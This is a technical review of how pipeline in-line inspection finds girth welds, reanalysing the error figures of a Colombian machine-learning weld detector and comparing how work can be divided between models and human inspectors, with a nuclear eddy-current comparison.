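# Dividing Decisions Between Machine-Learning Models and Inspectors in Pipeline Weld Inspection

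## Pipelines, welds and the people who inspect them

In-line inspection uses an instrumented tool that the fluid in a pipeline carries from one end to the other. Oil and gas companies use it to find corrosion, dents and cracks in underground steel. The tool's recording also shows the girth welds, which run around the circumference and join one length of pipe to the next. The company needs to know where these welds are before it can act on anything else in the recording. A line of ordinary length has thousands of them, and software can find them but makes mistakes. Arizmendi, Garcia and Quintero (2015), in *Automatic welding detection by an intelligent tool pipe inspection*, trained such software on data from a Colombian pipeline and left the doubtful points to an expert's experience and knowledge of the pipeline's design. They did not explain how to identify those points or how the expert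 should judge them. Any sensible division of the work between software and experts depends on what the tool records at a weld and how people use the weld's position.

### How a pipeline is built and inspected

Steel pipe typically comes in lengths of 12 metres, according to OMS's *Guide to pipe measurement and inspection*, and construction crews weld the lengths end to end. (The trade calls one such length a "joint" or "spool", which confuses newcomers, since the joint in this sense is the pipe and not the connection.) The Colombian inspection covered 36 km and about 3,000 welds, or one every 12 metres. In the Russian-language world's smaller lines the spacing can be tighter:

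 Katser, Kozitsin and Mozolin (2023), in *MFL Data Preprocessing and CNN-based Oil Pipeline Defects Detection*, a study from Moscow and Yerevan that does not name its pipeline, counted 1,462 welds in 15.16 km of pipe 219 mm across, or one every 10.4 metres. (The location of that line is therefore a guess, but the spacing is not.)

A pipe tally lists the pipe lengths, welds and fittings in a pipeline and their positions. The owner normally has one from construction, and each inspection produces another. Arizmendi and colleagues used the owner's tally as the ground truth for their software.

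The inspection tool, or "pig", enters the line through a trap, an oversized section of pipe with a door at the end. *In-line Inspection (ILI)* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), describes the procedure. The crew loads the tool and pressurises the trap, and the flow then drives the tool to a second trap at the receiving site. Cleaning and gauging tools go first, because debris degrades the data and a stuck tool can shut the line. Odometer wheels measure the distance travelled. The tool stores its readings on board, so the analysis starts only after the run. The tool in the study by Katser and colleagues had 64 sensors around its circumference and took a reading from each every 3.37 mm, which gave almost 4.5 million rows of data for 15 km of pipe.

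A girth weld affects each kind of sensor differently. The bead of weld metal that sticks out inside the pipe briefly slows the tool, which speeds up again once past it, and inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers) register this change in motion. Vibration sensors register stronger shaking at a weld than along most of the plain pipe. An ultrasonic tool measures wall thickness by sending pulses into the wall and timing the echoes from its inner and outer surfaces, and a weld bead disturbs the otherwise even pattern of echoes. Conventional ultrasonic tools need liquid between the sensor and the steel, so operators use them mainly in liquid lines.

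Magnetic tools are the most common. Magnets on the tool magnetise the pipe wall, and sensors measure the field that leaks out, which changes wherever the amount of metal changes. The direction of the change at a weld differs between sources. *(MFL) Data Analysis Basic Introduction* (Beuvink, 2022), a training slide deck from the inspection company ROSEN, gives the rule that more metal means lower magnetisation, while Katser and colleagues found that their readings rose at welds. ROSEN's search software accepts a swing in either direction. A model trained on one tool's recordings may therefore need retraining for another's.

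### Why operators need weld positions

The most immediate use is finding the right place to dig. When the tool finds corrosion, the inspection sheet gives the distance from a known reference point, such as a valve or a marker above the line, to the girth weld at the upstream end of the affected pipe length. It also gives the corrosion's distance from that weld and its position around the circumference. The crew exposes the weld and measures from there, so that errors built up over hundreds of metres of odometer reading do not affect the measurement over the last few metres.

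Crews still dig up the wrong length of pipe. The Pipeline Operators Forum's *Field verification procedures for in-line inspection* (2021), guidance from an international group of operators, gives a 90% probability that a crew is in the wrong place if it cannot find the reported anomaly. That figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measured rate, and the text dates largely from 2012; the Forum issued an updated version in December 2023. The 2021 remedy again depends on welds. The crew measures the length of the exposed pipe, and the wall thickness and lengthwise seam position of that pipe and its two neighbours. The inspection contractor can normally use these measurements to work out where the crew is and where it should have dug.

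An error in the weld list makes this harder because the list no longer matches the pipe in the trench. If the software misses a weld, two 12-metre lengths appear in the list as one 24-metre length, and corrosion 3 metres past the missing weld is listed as 15 metres past the previous one. If the software reports a weld that doesn't exist, one length appears as two shorter ones.

Operators also need welds to compare one inspection with the next, which they do to estimate how fast a pipe is corroding. Beuvink shows a stretch of pipe with no defects in 2012 and corrosion up to 85% deep in 2020. The analyst has to be sure that both recordings show the same piece of steel. *PL ILI Comparison Girth Weld Matching Data*, from the software vendor Cenosco's handbook, explains that above-ground markers, typically 2 km apart, do not fix positions accurately enough to match individual defects. Cenosco's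 program therefore matches the girth welds first, by comparing pipe lengths between the two runs. By default it allows a difference of 5%, or 60 cm on a 12-metre pipe. A missed weld would break the match at that point.

The inspection records depend on the same landmarks. In *Machine-Learning-Based Classification for Pipeline Corrosion with Monte Carlo Probabilistic Analysis*, Ismail, May and colleagues (2023) used four sets of records from pipelines in the United States, which listed each defect with a girth weld number, the length of the pipe and the defect's position within it. They describe manual processing of such data as slow, prone to error and open to biased judgement, though their study classified corrosion and did not measure how well people locate welds.

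Weld positions can also reveal unrecorded changes to the pipeline. Arizmendi and colleagues point out that the builder's list goes out of date as maintenance crews make repairs without reporting them. A crew that cuts out a damaged section and welds in a new one leaves girth welds that are not on the list. Thieves who weld valves onto pipelines to draw off the product also leave unrecorded welds, though these are not girth welds.

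An unexplained signal can be enough to justify excavation. UKOPA's *Verification of Features Identified by In-line Inspection* (2026) ranks features that design or operating records cannot explain second in its suggested order of priority for excavation, behind only those that threaten the pipeline immediately or in the short term.

### Locating a weld and judging whether it is sound

Locating a weld means deciding whether there is a weld at a given point, while judging its soundness means deciding whether it contains a crack, a void or some other flaw. Both tasks can use the same recording. *Complex Corrosion / True UHR*, from the inspection company ENTEGRA, describes images in which a sound girth weld appears as a fairly continuous line and a faulty one has a break in it. The line is enough for an analyst to locate the weld, but judging its soundness also requires deciding whether the break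 is a flaw in the weld or corrosion that extends into the pipe on either side.

Research papers often use "weld detection" or "weld recognition" to mean both finding welds and recognising defects in them. Arizmendi and colleagues distinguished the two tasks, saying that earlier work had recognised defects in welds, while they wanted to find where the welds were.

Defects can be considerably harder to detect than welds. Katser and colleagues cut their recording into short windows and trained a neural network to sort them into healthy pipe, defects and welds. In one version, the network recognised 98.2% of the windows that contained welds but only 76.8% of those that contained defects. These figures cover defects in general, because the study left the separation of good welds from bad ones to future work. Only 34 of its 1,462 welds had defects. Still, one would expect the gap, because a girth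 weld runs all the way round the pipe and recurs every ten metres or so, while a defect may be small and can have almost any shape.

Most of the evidence on how reliably people and machines inspect metal concerns flaws. It comes from non-destructive testing (NDT), which means examining a part for flaws without damaging it, in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and pipelines. This evidence is useful for weld location because it shows how people handle faint signals and respond to a computer's suggestions. Its error rates do not transfer directly, because someone looking for girth welds usually has a pipe tally, even if it is out of date, and a good idea of how far away the next weld should be. No such list exists for cracks.

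### From the signal to the excavation

The operator runs the pipeline and is responsible for its safety. It hires an inspection contractor, which supplies the tool, downloads the recording and writes the report. The inspector, the qualified person who decides doubtful cases, is usually a data analyst who works for the contractor and examines signals on a screen. A field inspector examines the pipe itself once a crew has exposed it.

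In Great Britain, the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats in-line inspection as good practice for onshore pipelines. In the United States, the federal pipeline regulator added sections on in-line inspection to its rules in 2017 and 2020 (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022, *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification*).

Beuvink's slides show how the recording becomes a report at one large contractor. Staff first check that the data are complete and usable. Software then searches for girth welds by looking for a swing in the signal across a set percentage of the sensors around the pipe. This makes sense because a weld crosses all of them and a patch of corrosion usually does not. Each hit goes, with its distance along the line, into a "reference" database, which also holds valves, bends and markers. Suspected anomalies go into a separate database.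 Analysts verify the references before the anomalies.

The work is already divided between software and people. UKOPA's guide to in-line inspection describes feature identification as a combination of algorithms, which differ between vendors, and human interpretation, which differs between analysts. The most useful figures would be how often ROSEN's analysts reject a weld that the software has found or add one that it has missed, but Beuvink does not report them.

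The contractor's final report contains the new pipe tally, a list of anomalies and the sheets that guide excavation. The operator compares the findings with its records and chooses which features to dig up. In the trench, the field inspector measures the feature and its distance from the reference girth weld. The operator sends these results back to the contractor, which can use them to improve its analysis.

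This feedback is valuable but patchy. Operators dig where they suspect damage, and UKOPA considers excavation unnecessary where the features are insignificant or match those from an earlier run. A weld error several kilometres from the nearest trench could easily persist into the next inspection.

### Counting the errors

A weld-location classifier is a model that labels each point or stretch of the recording as weld or no weld. A missed weld is a real weld that the model or an inspector labels as no weld. A false call is a report of a weld or, in flaw detection, a flaw that does not exist. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 stretches of pipe.

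| | Weld present | No weld present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "weld" | 980 | 90 (false calls) | 1,070 |
| Labelled "no weld" | 20 (missed welds) | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real welds that the model labels as welds, here 980 / 1,000, or 98%. Katser and colleagues call this recall. Specificity is the share of non-weld stretches that the model labels correctly, here 8,910 / 9,000, or 99%. Each measure uses only one column of the table, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a program that labelled everything "weld" would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

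The base rate is the share of all examined points that really are welds, here 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. It depends on how finely one divides the recording. Katser and colleagues used windows that each covered about 22 cm of pipe, and 1,412 of their 13,813 windows contained a weld, a base rate of 10.2%. The Colombian recording had about 3,000 welds in 2,150,835 individual records. If each weld counts as one record, the base rate is 0.14%, or roughly one in 700, even though the distance between welds is almost the same in both pipelines.

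## How a weld-location classifier works and what its error figure means

The Colombian recording has roughly one weld per 700 records, so a program that labelled every record "no weld" would be right 99.86% of the time but would find no welds. Arizmendi and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing on small sets with equal numbers of weld and non-weld points. Their best model misclassified 4 of 600 test points. That is a good result, but it does not carry over directly to a pipeline where welds are rare. The error rate they reported for this model is also probably not the share of points it misclassified.

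### Preparing the data

The recording, about 3 GB of data, came from a September 2012 inspection of a line 12 inches (about 30 cm) in diameter. A Colombian corrosion research institute had developed the tool, called ITION. The team found no earlier work that recognised welds from inertial data.

Experts listed the 12 variables they use to identify a weld, and these became the inputs. They were rotation, acceleration and magnetic field, each measured along three axes, plus two vibration readings and the distance travelled. The magnetic sensors picked up magnetism that an earlier pass of magnets had left in the pipe. The team then removed readings outside the limits the experts had set, along with everything the tool recorded while it sat in the launch trap.

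The model's answers were checked against the owner's pipe tally, which may have been out of date. If a repair crew had added a weld without reporting it and the model found it, that correct answer would have been counted as a false call. Even one such case would matter, because the best model made only three false calls in total.

The team built twenty training files of increasing size and selected four of them, with 148, 642, 1,464 and 1,838 points. The printed results cover only the largest, which had 919 weld points and 919 non-weld points from one section of the line. The test file had 300 of each and came from the final section of the same run. Separating the two sections was sound, because randomly splitting points from the whole line could have put near-copies of the training data in the test file.

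The paper does not explain how the non-weld points were chosen. Plain pipe is probably easy to reject, but a valve, bend or repair sleeve may look much more like a weld. A random sample of 300 points would contain very few of these features.

### Two kinds of model

The team compared a support vector machine with a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is close to one value for welds and a different value for everything else.

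A support vector machine treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension for every input. It looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, with some allowance for points on the wrong side. For a new record *x*, it calculates

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here the xᵢ are the training records, and yᵢ is +1 for a weld and −1 for a non-weld. Training sets the constant b and the weights αᵢ, which are zero for records far from the boundary. The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar two records are. The classifier labels a record x "weld" if f(x) is above zero. The team used the Pearson universal kernel, whose adjustable shape lets the boundary curve.

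Both models judged one record at a time, using 12 inputs that describe a single moment. This is a limitation because the slowing and speeding up that mark a weld form a sequence. An inspector looking at the same trace sees the readings before and after, and also knows that the last weld was about 12 metres back.

The team trained each model twice, first with all 12 inputs and then with a smaller set chosen by an algorithm in Weka, a free data-mining package. The algorithm favours inputs that help predict the right answer without duplicating each other. It kept acceleration along the pipe, magnetic field along the pipe, and one of the two vibration readings. The tool had already filtered that vibration signal during the run to reduce noise and make welds stand out.

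### The results

The team tested every model with tenfold cross-validation: they divided the 1,838 training points into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They also tested each model on the 600 points from the end of the run. The table combines both sets of results. The last column was calculated for this report from the team's sensitivity and specificity figures and the equal numbers of weld and non-weld points.

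| Model | Inputs | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Printed "error rate" | Share of points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 12 | Cross-validation | 99.2% | 99.0% | 2.67% | 0.87% |
| Neural network | 12 | 600 points | 99.7% | 89.3% | 12.19% | 5.50% |
| Neural network | 3 | Cross-validation | 98.6% | 98.9% | 3.67% | 1.25% |
| Neural network | 3 | 600 points | 100% | 98.0% | 4.98% | 1.00% |
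| Support vector machine | 12 | Cross-validation | 99.2% | 99.3% | 1.41% | 0.71% |
| Support vector machine | 12 | 600 points | 99.7% | 93.0% | 7.33% | 3.67% |
| Support vector machine | 3 | Cross-validation | 98.3% | 99.1% | 2.61% | 1.31% |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 600 points | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1.33% | 0.67% |

The target was an error rate below 10% on both tests. Only the neural network with all 12 inputs missed this target, and the team preferred the support vector machine with three inputs. They report the overall performance as an "efficiency" of 90 to 98% in the abstract but as an error below 5% in the conclusions.

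Removing nine inputs made both models slightly worse in cross-validation but much better on the 600 new points. The support vector machine went from 13 errors to 24 in cross-validation, and from 22 to 4 on the new points. The models with all the inputs had probably learned peculiarities of the section they were trained on. Distance travelled is the input most likely to have caused this, because it is not a general feature of welds and every new point lay at the far end of the line. The team did not test this explanation, which would have required removing only the distance reading.

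Arizmendi and colleagues also point out that the selection algorithm stopped choosing rotation data as the training sets grew, and that the best results came from the models without it. They say that this contradicts the opinion of the experts, who use rotation data when they look for welds. The evidence is too weak to show this, because the algorithm can drop an informative input if other inputs already provide the same information, and the experiment removed six other inputs at the same time. Rotation might help in unusual places, such as bends, that a small sample hardly covers. The rotation trace is also useful to an inspector who has to check the model's answer, because the model has not already used it.

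An error rate describes a set of points and does not show which of them are wrong. The study leaves the model's errors to an expert, who therefore also needs some measure of uncertainty for each point.

The results probably look slightly better than they should, because the team chose the best model by its score on 600 test points and then reported that same score. If a model missed the target, the team planned to return to the training stage and try new settings. The model that scores best in this kind of selection has usually benefited from some luck. The effect may be small here, since the difference between 4 errors and 22 is large, but a second test set would have shown how large it was.

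### What the "error rate" measures

The sensitivity of 99.7% means one missed weld in 300, and the specificity of 99.0% means three false calls in 300. That makes 4 errors on 600 points, or 0.67%. The error rate of 1.33%, as most readers would understand it, would mean 8 errors.

The printed figure is exactly double the rate calculated from the error count. The same is true of the other three results for the support vector machine, so the doubling is unlikely to be a coincidence. In cross-validation with all inputs, for example, 13 errors in 1,838 points is 0.707%, but the team printed 1.41%.

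The probable source is a statistic that Weka prints alongside the ordinary error rate, called the relative absolute error. It compares the model's total error with that of a crude alternative that gives every point the average value:

relative absolute error = Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ |ȳ − yᵢ|

In this formula, yᵢ is 1 for a weld and 0 for a non-weld, pᵢ is the model's output, and ȳ is the average of the labels. In a balanced set ȳ is 0.5, so the crude alternative is off by 0.5 at every point, and its errors over 600 points total 300. A support vector machine that outputs only 0 or 1 adds 1 to the numerator for each mistake and nothing for a correct answer. Four mistakes therefore give 4/300, or 1.33%.

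The neural network's figures support this reading. Its output is graded, so a correctly labelled weld that scores 0.9 still adds 0.1 to the total. Its printed error should therefore usually be more than double its share of mistakes, and the multiple should vary. In the table, the multiple ranges from about 2.2 to 5. This reading is still an inference, because Arizmendi and colleagues do not define their error rate.

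If the inference is right, the models' error rates were lower than the printed figures. The neural network with 12 inputs failed the 10% target with a printed error of 12.19%, but on that reading it misclassified 5.5% of the points and would have passed. The target itself means little, though, unless we know what share of the points are welds. If the 36 km line were divided into one-metre stretches, 3,000 of which contained a weld, a program that never reported a weld would be wrong on 8.3% of the stretches and would meet the target.

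It is also unclear which errors in the results are false positives and which are misses. In its written explanation, the team defines a false positive as the model answering "false" when the truth was "true", which is usually called a miss. The figures above follow the normal meaning of the column headings. If the team reversed the classes throughout, the best model missed three welds and made one false call.

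### How much 600 points can prove

One miss in 300 welds is a rate of 0.33%, but a slightly different set of 300 could easily have produced none or three. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The exact binomial method gives an interval of 0.01% to 1.8% for one miss in 300 and 0.2% to 2.9% for three false calls in 300.

Across 3,000 welds, the first interval ranges from less than one missed weld to about 55. An operator might accept one missed weld in 36 km, but 55 would spoil much of the pipe tally. The test cannot distinguish between these outcomes, and the number of test points needed to do so is a matter for acceptance testing. The intervals assume that the test points are independent and typical of the line. They account for sampling variation, but not for a new pipeline, a different tool or a mistake in the tally.

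### From balanced points to a whole line

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common welds are, at least in principle. The proportion of the model's weld calls that are correct depends on it very strongly. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, then

share of weld calls that are correct = s·b / [s·b + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

On the balanced test set, b was 0.5, and 299 of the best model's 302 weld calls (99%) were correct. The next table applies the model's sensitivity of 99.7% and specificity of 99.0% to the whole Colombian line. The first column of figures assumes that the software judges each record separately, and the second assumes that it judges one-metre stretches.

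| | Every record | One-metre stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Points judged | 2,150,835 | 36,000 |
| Real welds | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Base rate | 0.14% | 8.3% |
| Welds found | 2,991 | 2,991 |
| False calls | about 21,500 | 330 |
| Weld calls that are correct | 12% | 90% |

If judged record by record, the model would produce about seven false calls for every weld it found, or one false call every 1.7 metres of pipe, which is too many for an inspector to check usefully. Judging it by the metre would reduce the false calls to 330 over the whole line, which an inspector could review, but the model misses nine welds either way.

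The calculation assumes that the 600 test points are typical of the entire line, which is doubtful if the non-weld points were mostly plain pipe. It also counts only one record or one stretch per weld. The records are less than 2 cm apart on average, so each weld probably disturbs several of them, which would put the number of weld records above 3,000. If the team reversed the two classes, record-by-record judgement would give about 7,200 false calls, and 29% of weld calls would be correct. Sampling error alone means that the figure of 21,500 false calls could be anything from about 4,000 to 62,000, based on the confidence interval given above.

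The most questionable assumption, in the second column, is that specificity would also be 99.0% for one-metre stretches. The team measured it on single records, and each stretch contains about 60 of them. If each record had an independent 1% chance of a false call, and one call were enough to label the stretch "weld", 45% of the empty stretches, or almost 15,000, would carry a false weld. Real errors tend to cluster, since whatever disturbs one reading usually disturbs the next, so the true figure would be lower. But the published test does not establish the 90% in the table. A developer would have to design a model for stretches and demonstrate that it achieves that figure.

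Fairly simple steps can reduce false calls. Software can merge neighbouring hits into one, require a higher score before it reports a weld (though it will then miss more welds), or reject hits that don't fit the normal spacing. An inspector can then compare the remaining hits with the pipe tally. Arizmendi and colleagues report none of these steps. Their model is better understood as the first stage of a weld finder than as a complete one, and a second stage would need to reduce its false calls before the results reached a person.

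### Weld-location models since 2015

Most later developers have moved to models that use a longer piece of the recording. INGU, which inspects pipelines with free-floating sensors, had a strong reason to do so because its device has no odometer wheels, and the company uses the welds to convert the time of a reading into a distance. Byington, van Pol and van Pol describe INGU's weld finder in Pipeline Technology Journal's *Data Science & Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It is a neural network that takes the magnetic field along three axes, and its total strength, and gives every data point a score for "weld" and "no weld". A search for peaks in the scores then produces a list of welds, which keeps several hits on one weld from being listed as separate welds.

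The network's field of view covers several pipe lengths. Its developers wanted this because some welds are plain peaks in the magnetic signal, while others are so faint that people recognise them only from the average spacing of nearby welds. They expanded about 100,000 examples of welds to 3 million training samples by stretching, reversing and rescaling the recordings, and by swapping the three axes, which is valid for a sensor that tumbles freely. They report that welds are visible in the magnetic data in more than 95% of pipelines. If the sensor rides on the back of a cleaning pig instead, the network can also use acceleration and rotation data, and the developers found this combination more effective than any single sensor. INGU's network therefore uses the rotation data that the Colombian selection algorithm discarded, although the article does not measure how much rotation contributes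 on its own.

Katser and colleagues raised their network's recognition of weld windows from 98.2% to 99.7% by scaling the whole recording together instead of scaling each window separately. On 282 weld windows, that means one miss instead of five. The same change reduced defect recognition from 76.8% to 64.1%, so the best settings for locating welds may be poor for finding damage.

Ultrasound can locate a weld that doesn't show on the surface, because weld metal has a different grain structure from the plate around it and scatters more sound. In *Using Phased Array Ultrasound to Localize Probes During the Inspection of Welds*, Gilmour, Ulrichsen and colleagues (2023) worked with a flat plate of naval steel whose weld they had ground smooth. Their program uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. It keeps the brightest part of each ultrasonic image, removes small specks and takes the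 widest remaining object as the weld. They preferred fixed rules partly because they expected industries such as UK defence to be slow to accept AI, and partly because some industries cannot release the images needed for training.

The next table sets out the tests behind these methods.

| Source | Signal | Test data | Result | On a line not used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizmendi and colleagues | Acceleration, magnetic field, vibration | 600 points, 50% welds | 0.3% of welds missed, false calls at 1.0% of other points | No, the end of the same run |
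| Katser and colleagues | Magnetic | 1,008 windows, 28% welds | 0.3 to 1.8% of welds missed | No, the same run |
| Pipeline Technology Journal (INGU) | Magnetic, with or without inertial | Validation recordings, number not given | 3 to 5% false negatives, 1 to 2% false positives | Not stated |
| Gilmour and colleagues | Ultrasonic | 390 scans of one plate | Average position error of 0.8 mm | Not applicable: one plate, no training |

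These results don't support ranking the methods, because the teams tested them under different conditions. INGU's reported miss rate is the highest of the three pipeline models and would mean 90 to 150 missed welds on a line with 3,000. But its network had to search continuous data from many surveys for every weld, however faint. The other two teams each used a single recording and gave their models preselected points or windows. INGU's labellers also disagreed on 0.1 to 2% of welds, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

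The false positive rate for INGU's network is harder to interpret, because the article does not define it. If it means that 1 to 2% of reported welds are false, a line with 3,000 reported welds would have roughly 30 to 60 false ones. If it is instead a share of all data points, the number of false welds could be far larger, for the same reason as in the Colombian example.

Welds made up 28% of the windows in Katser and colleagues' test set but about 10% of those in the whole pipeline recording, because they held back a fifth of the weld windows for testing and only a twentieth of the healthy ones. When they scaled each window separately, the network misclassified 11 of the 584 healthy test windows as welds or defects. At that rate, it would misclassify about 220 of the 11,690 healthy windows in the whole recording, which had 1,412 weld windows.

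The average error of 0.8 mm reported by Gilmour and colleagues measures how closely the program can place a weld that is certainly there, not how often it would report one in plain steel. *基于ResNet18-ECA的管道焊缝交点定位方法*, a Chinese paper on magnetic recordings, also reports position errors. It describes a neural network that locates the points where a girth weld crosses the spiral seam of a pipe, which help to identify a particular pipe length. On 20 samples kept out of training, the network placed these crossings to within 20 mm along the pipe and 84 mm around it. *Application of Weld Scar Recognition in Small-Diameter Transportation Pipeline Positioning System* describes a signal-processing method that picks out the jolt at each weld from noisy inertial data and uses the regular spacing of welds to correct the tool's estimated position.

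Pooled accuracy figures also make comparison difficult. *Attention Module Magnetic Flux Leakage Linked Deep Residual Network* reports that a network identified six types of pipeline feature and defect in magnetic images with 97.7% accuracy. A single figure for all six can hide poor accuracy on any one type, particularly a rare one.

In *Bringing Algorithms to State-of-the-Art*, Jover, Ferrer and Caro present a deep-learning weld detector that works with several kinds of inspection tool without adjustment. They claim it is more accurate than older algorithms in difficult places, though their abstract does not quantify the improvement. They say the older algorithms struggle with noisy data, sleeves, stretches with many installations, and welds that make the sensor carriers jump or lift away from the wall. Even without figures, this list is a reasonable starting point for an inspector deciding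 where to distrust a model.

### Shared data and unfamiliar pipelines

Developers cannot easily compare their models because they rarely share recordings. In *PipeMFL-240K*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) list 13 earlier studies of object detection in magnetic pipeline images, none of which made its data public. Their own collection, released in February 2026, has 240,320 images from 11 pipelines totalling about 1,480 km. Six analysts marked 191,530 objects in the images.

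Unfortunately for weld location, the 12 object types do not include ordinary girth welds. The analysts labeled 20,358 girth weld anomalies, each of which shows where a girth weld must be, but they did not label the sound welds. This omission is surprising because Qu and colleagues stress that crews need landmarks such as valves and bends to dig in the right place. A team with access to the weld lists for these pipelines could add the missing labels.

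The results on this collection are for flaws and fittings, and they are much worse than any reported for weld location. Qu and colleagues tried 22 versions of standard object detectors. The one that found the most objects found 51% of them, and only 15% of its detections were correct. Most of the objects were small patches of metal loss, so a weld detector would probably do considerably better on the same images. Still, the results show how far performance can fall when the data include many pipelines and a realistic mixture of small and rare objects.

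Even this collection does not provide a test on an unfamiliar pipeline. Qu and colleagues split the images 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets, with a similar mix of objects in each. They do not report keeping all the images from a pipeline in the same set, so neighbouring images from one pipe may appear in both the training and test sets.

The classifier will probably make more errors on a new line. Katser and colleagues note that magnetic recordings vary with pipe size, wall thickness and sensor arrangement, and they left testing on other data to later work. *Advances in intelligent defect recognition method for oil and gas pipeline weld* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with models that detect flaws in X-ray images of pipeline welds: those trained on one range of pipe diameters often transfer poorly to others. The loss of accuracy should be smaller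 for girth welds, which are simpler and more regular than flaws. How much smaller is unknown for the Colombian model, because its published results come from only one run of one tool through one pipe.

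## Ways of dividing the work between model and inspector

Arizmendi and colleagues proposed that the software label the line and an expert settle the doubtful points. Industries that look for flaws in metal have tried several other ways of dividing the work, and each misses a different set of the model's errors. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), sorts these divisions into four cases. ENIQ wrote the guidance for flaw detection in nuclear power plants, but the four cases also fit weld location with some adjustment.

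### The four cases of use

In the most cautious arrangement, an inspector analyses all the data and the model then screens the same data independently. The model's result may confirm the inspector's or expose a mistake. This arrangement is the most expensive because it adds the cost of the model and of settling differences to that of a full human analysis. ENIQ warns that the model's results may influence inspectors even when the two analyses are meant to be independent.

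For weld location, an analyst would mark every girth weld, and the software would then produce a second list to compare with the first. The pipeline operator could make this comparison without the contractor's help by running its own model on the recording and checking the result against the pipe tally it received.

In the next case, the inspector still analyses everything but sees the model's alerts while doing so. The inspector can correct any of the model's errors, but false welds are probably easier to catch than missed ones, because an alert prompts a second look and nothing on the screen marks a missed weld. Inspectors also sometimes accept wrong alerts and reject correct ones.

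Alternatively, the inspector looks only at what the model has flagged. This saves time, and the inspector can still remove false calls, but no one sees a weld or flaw that the model has missed. ENIQ therefore assigns responsibility for the unflagged areas to the model. It puts some automatic data processing done before human analysis in the same category, which makes sense because a filter can also remove something the inspector needed to see.

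ROSEN's procedure, in which software searches for girth welds and analysts verify the results, could belong to either of these cases, depending on whether the analysts also examine the pipe between the welds the software flags.

In the last case, nobody reviews the model's labels, so every error stays in the pipe tally until something exposes it, such as a crew digging up the wrong length of pipe.

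The Colombian proposal falls between flagged-only review and full automation. In flagged-only review, the inspector checks every point the model labels "weld", however high its score. Under the Colombian proposal, the inspector checks only the points with doubtful scores, whichever label the model gave them. This should mean less work, and it gives the inspector a chance to recover some missed welds. But false welds and missed welds with confident scores go into the tally without review.

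The next table applies these arrangements to the Colombian line, divided into 36,000 one-metre stretches. It uses the earlier and probably optimistic estimate of 9 missed welds and 330 false calls, and shows how many of these errors a perfect inspector could correct.

| Arrangement | Stretches the inspector examines | Missed welds within reach | False calls within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks a completed human analysis | 36,000 | 9 | 330 |
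| Inspector analyses everything with alerts | 36,000 | 9 | 330 |
| Inspector sees only what the model flags | 3,321 | 0 | 330 |
| Inspector sees only doubtful points | Depends on the limits for referral | Only those with doubtful scores | Only those with doubtful scores |
| Model works alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flagged-only review saves much less work than the 91% it appears to save. The 3,321 flags would come about every 11 metres, so an inspector who checked all of them would scroll through almost the entire recording. This arrangement works well for finding flaws because they are usually rare, but welds are common, so the real saving comes from accepting the obvious ones without review.

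The regular spacing of welds also helps. A missed weld normally leaves a double-length pipe in the list, which simple software can find and refer to the inspector. This works less well around repairs. If a crew has replaced 2 metres in the middle of a 12-metre pipe, the correct lengths are 5, 2 and 5 metres. Missing one of the new welds gives 7 and 5, which could pass for two ordinary short pieces.

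### Steam generator tubes: two analyses and a resolution

The nuclear industry has long divided this kind of work. A steam generator contains thin metal tubes that keep the reactor's coolant separate from the water that becomes steam. During a shutdown, inspectors pass a coil through hundreds or thousands of these tubes. The coil induces electric currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall, and a crack disturbs them enough to change the coil's signal.

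A primary and a secondary analyst examine the recording independently, and resolution analysts then deal with the differences. The NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin*, published in 2009 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out the rules for one such exercise:

- If both analysts report a flaw, two resolution analysts review it.
- If only one reports a flaw, the resolution analysts decide.
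- If the resolution analysts disagree in either situation, an independent analyst has the final say.
- If both the primary and the secondary analyst report no flaw, nobody looks again.

The last rule saves most of the work, but it can also let a flaw through. The arrangement relies on the two analysts not missing the same flaws.

Argonne National Laboratory ran the exercise on a mock steam generator with 400 tubes, each made of nine sections about 30 cm long. The tubes contained hundreds of flaws, along with dents and deposits that produce confusing signals. A qualified crew recorded the data in 1999, and eleven industry teams analysed the same recordings. The foreword describes teams of three, with one analyst in each role, although the rules above require more people for the resolution stage. Primary and secondary analysts did not communicate, and could discuss their reports with the resolution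 analysts only after submitting them.

In plain tube and at the plates that support the tubes, the teams had a probability of detection above 95% for the most dangerous cracks, those that would leak or fail at three times the normal pressure difference. It was lower at the tube-sheet, the thick plate that holds the tube ends, at about 75% for cracks on the inner surface. These results come from the resolution analysts' reports, so they describe whole teams and do not show how much the second analyst contributed.

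Argonne also checked for false calls on 522 sections without cracks, which gave the eleven teams 5,742 chances to make one. The teams made false calls in 0.1% of cases in plain tube, 1.7% at support plates and 6% at the tube-sheet. The first two rates may be higher in the field, because the mock-up's recordings had about half as much background noise as those from seven real plants. The lower noise probably improved the detection figures as well.

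Most teams performed similarly, but not on every task. For inner-surface cracks at support plates, there was a less than 0.1% probability that the gap between the best and worst teams was due to chance. An operator that relies on one team could therefore get a noticeably worse inspection than one that uses another team, even though both teams have passed the same exams.

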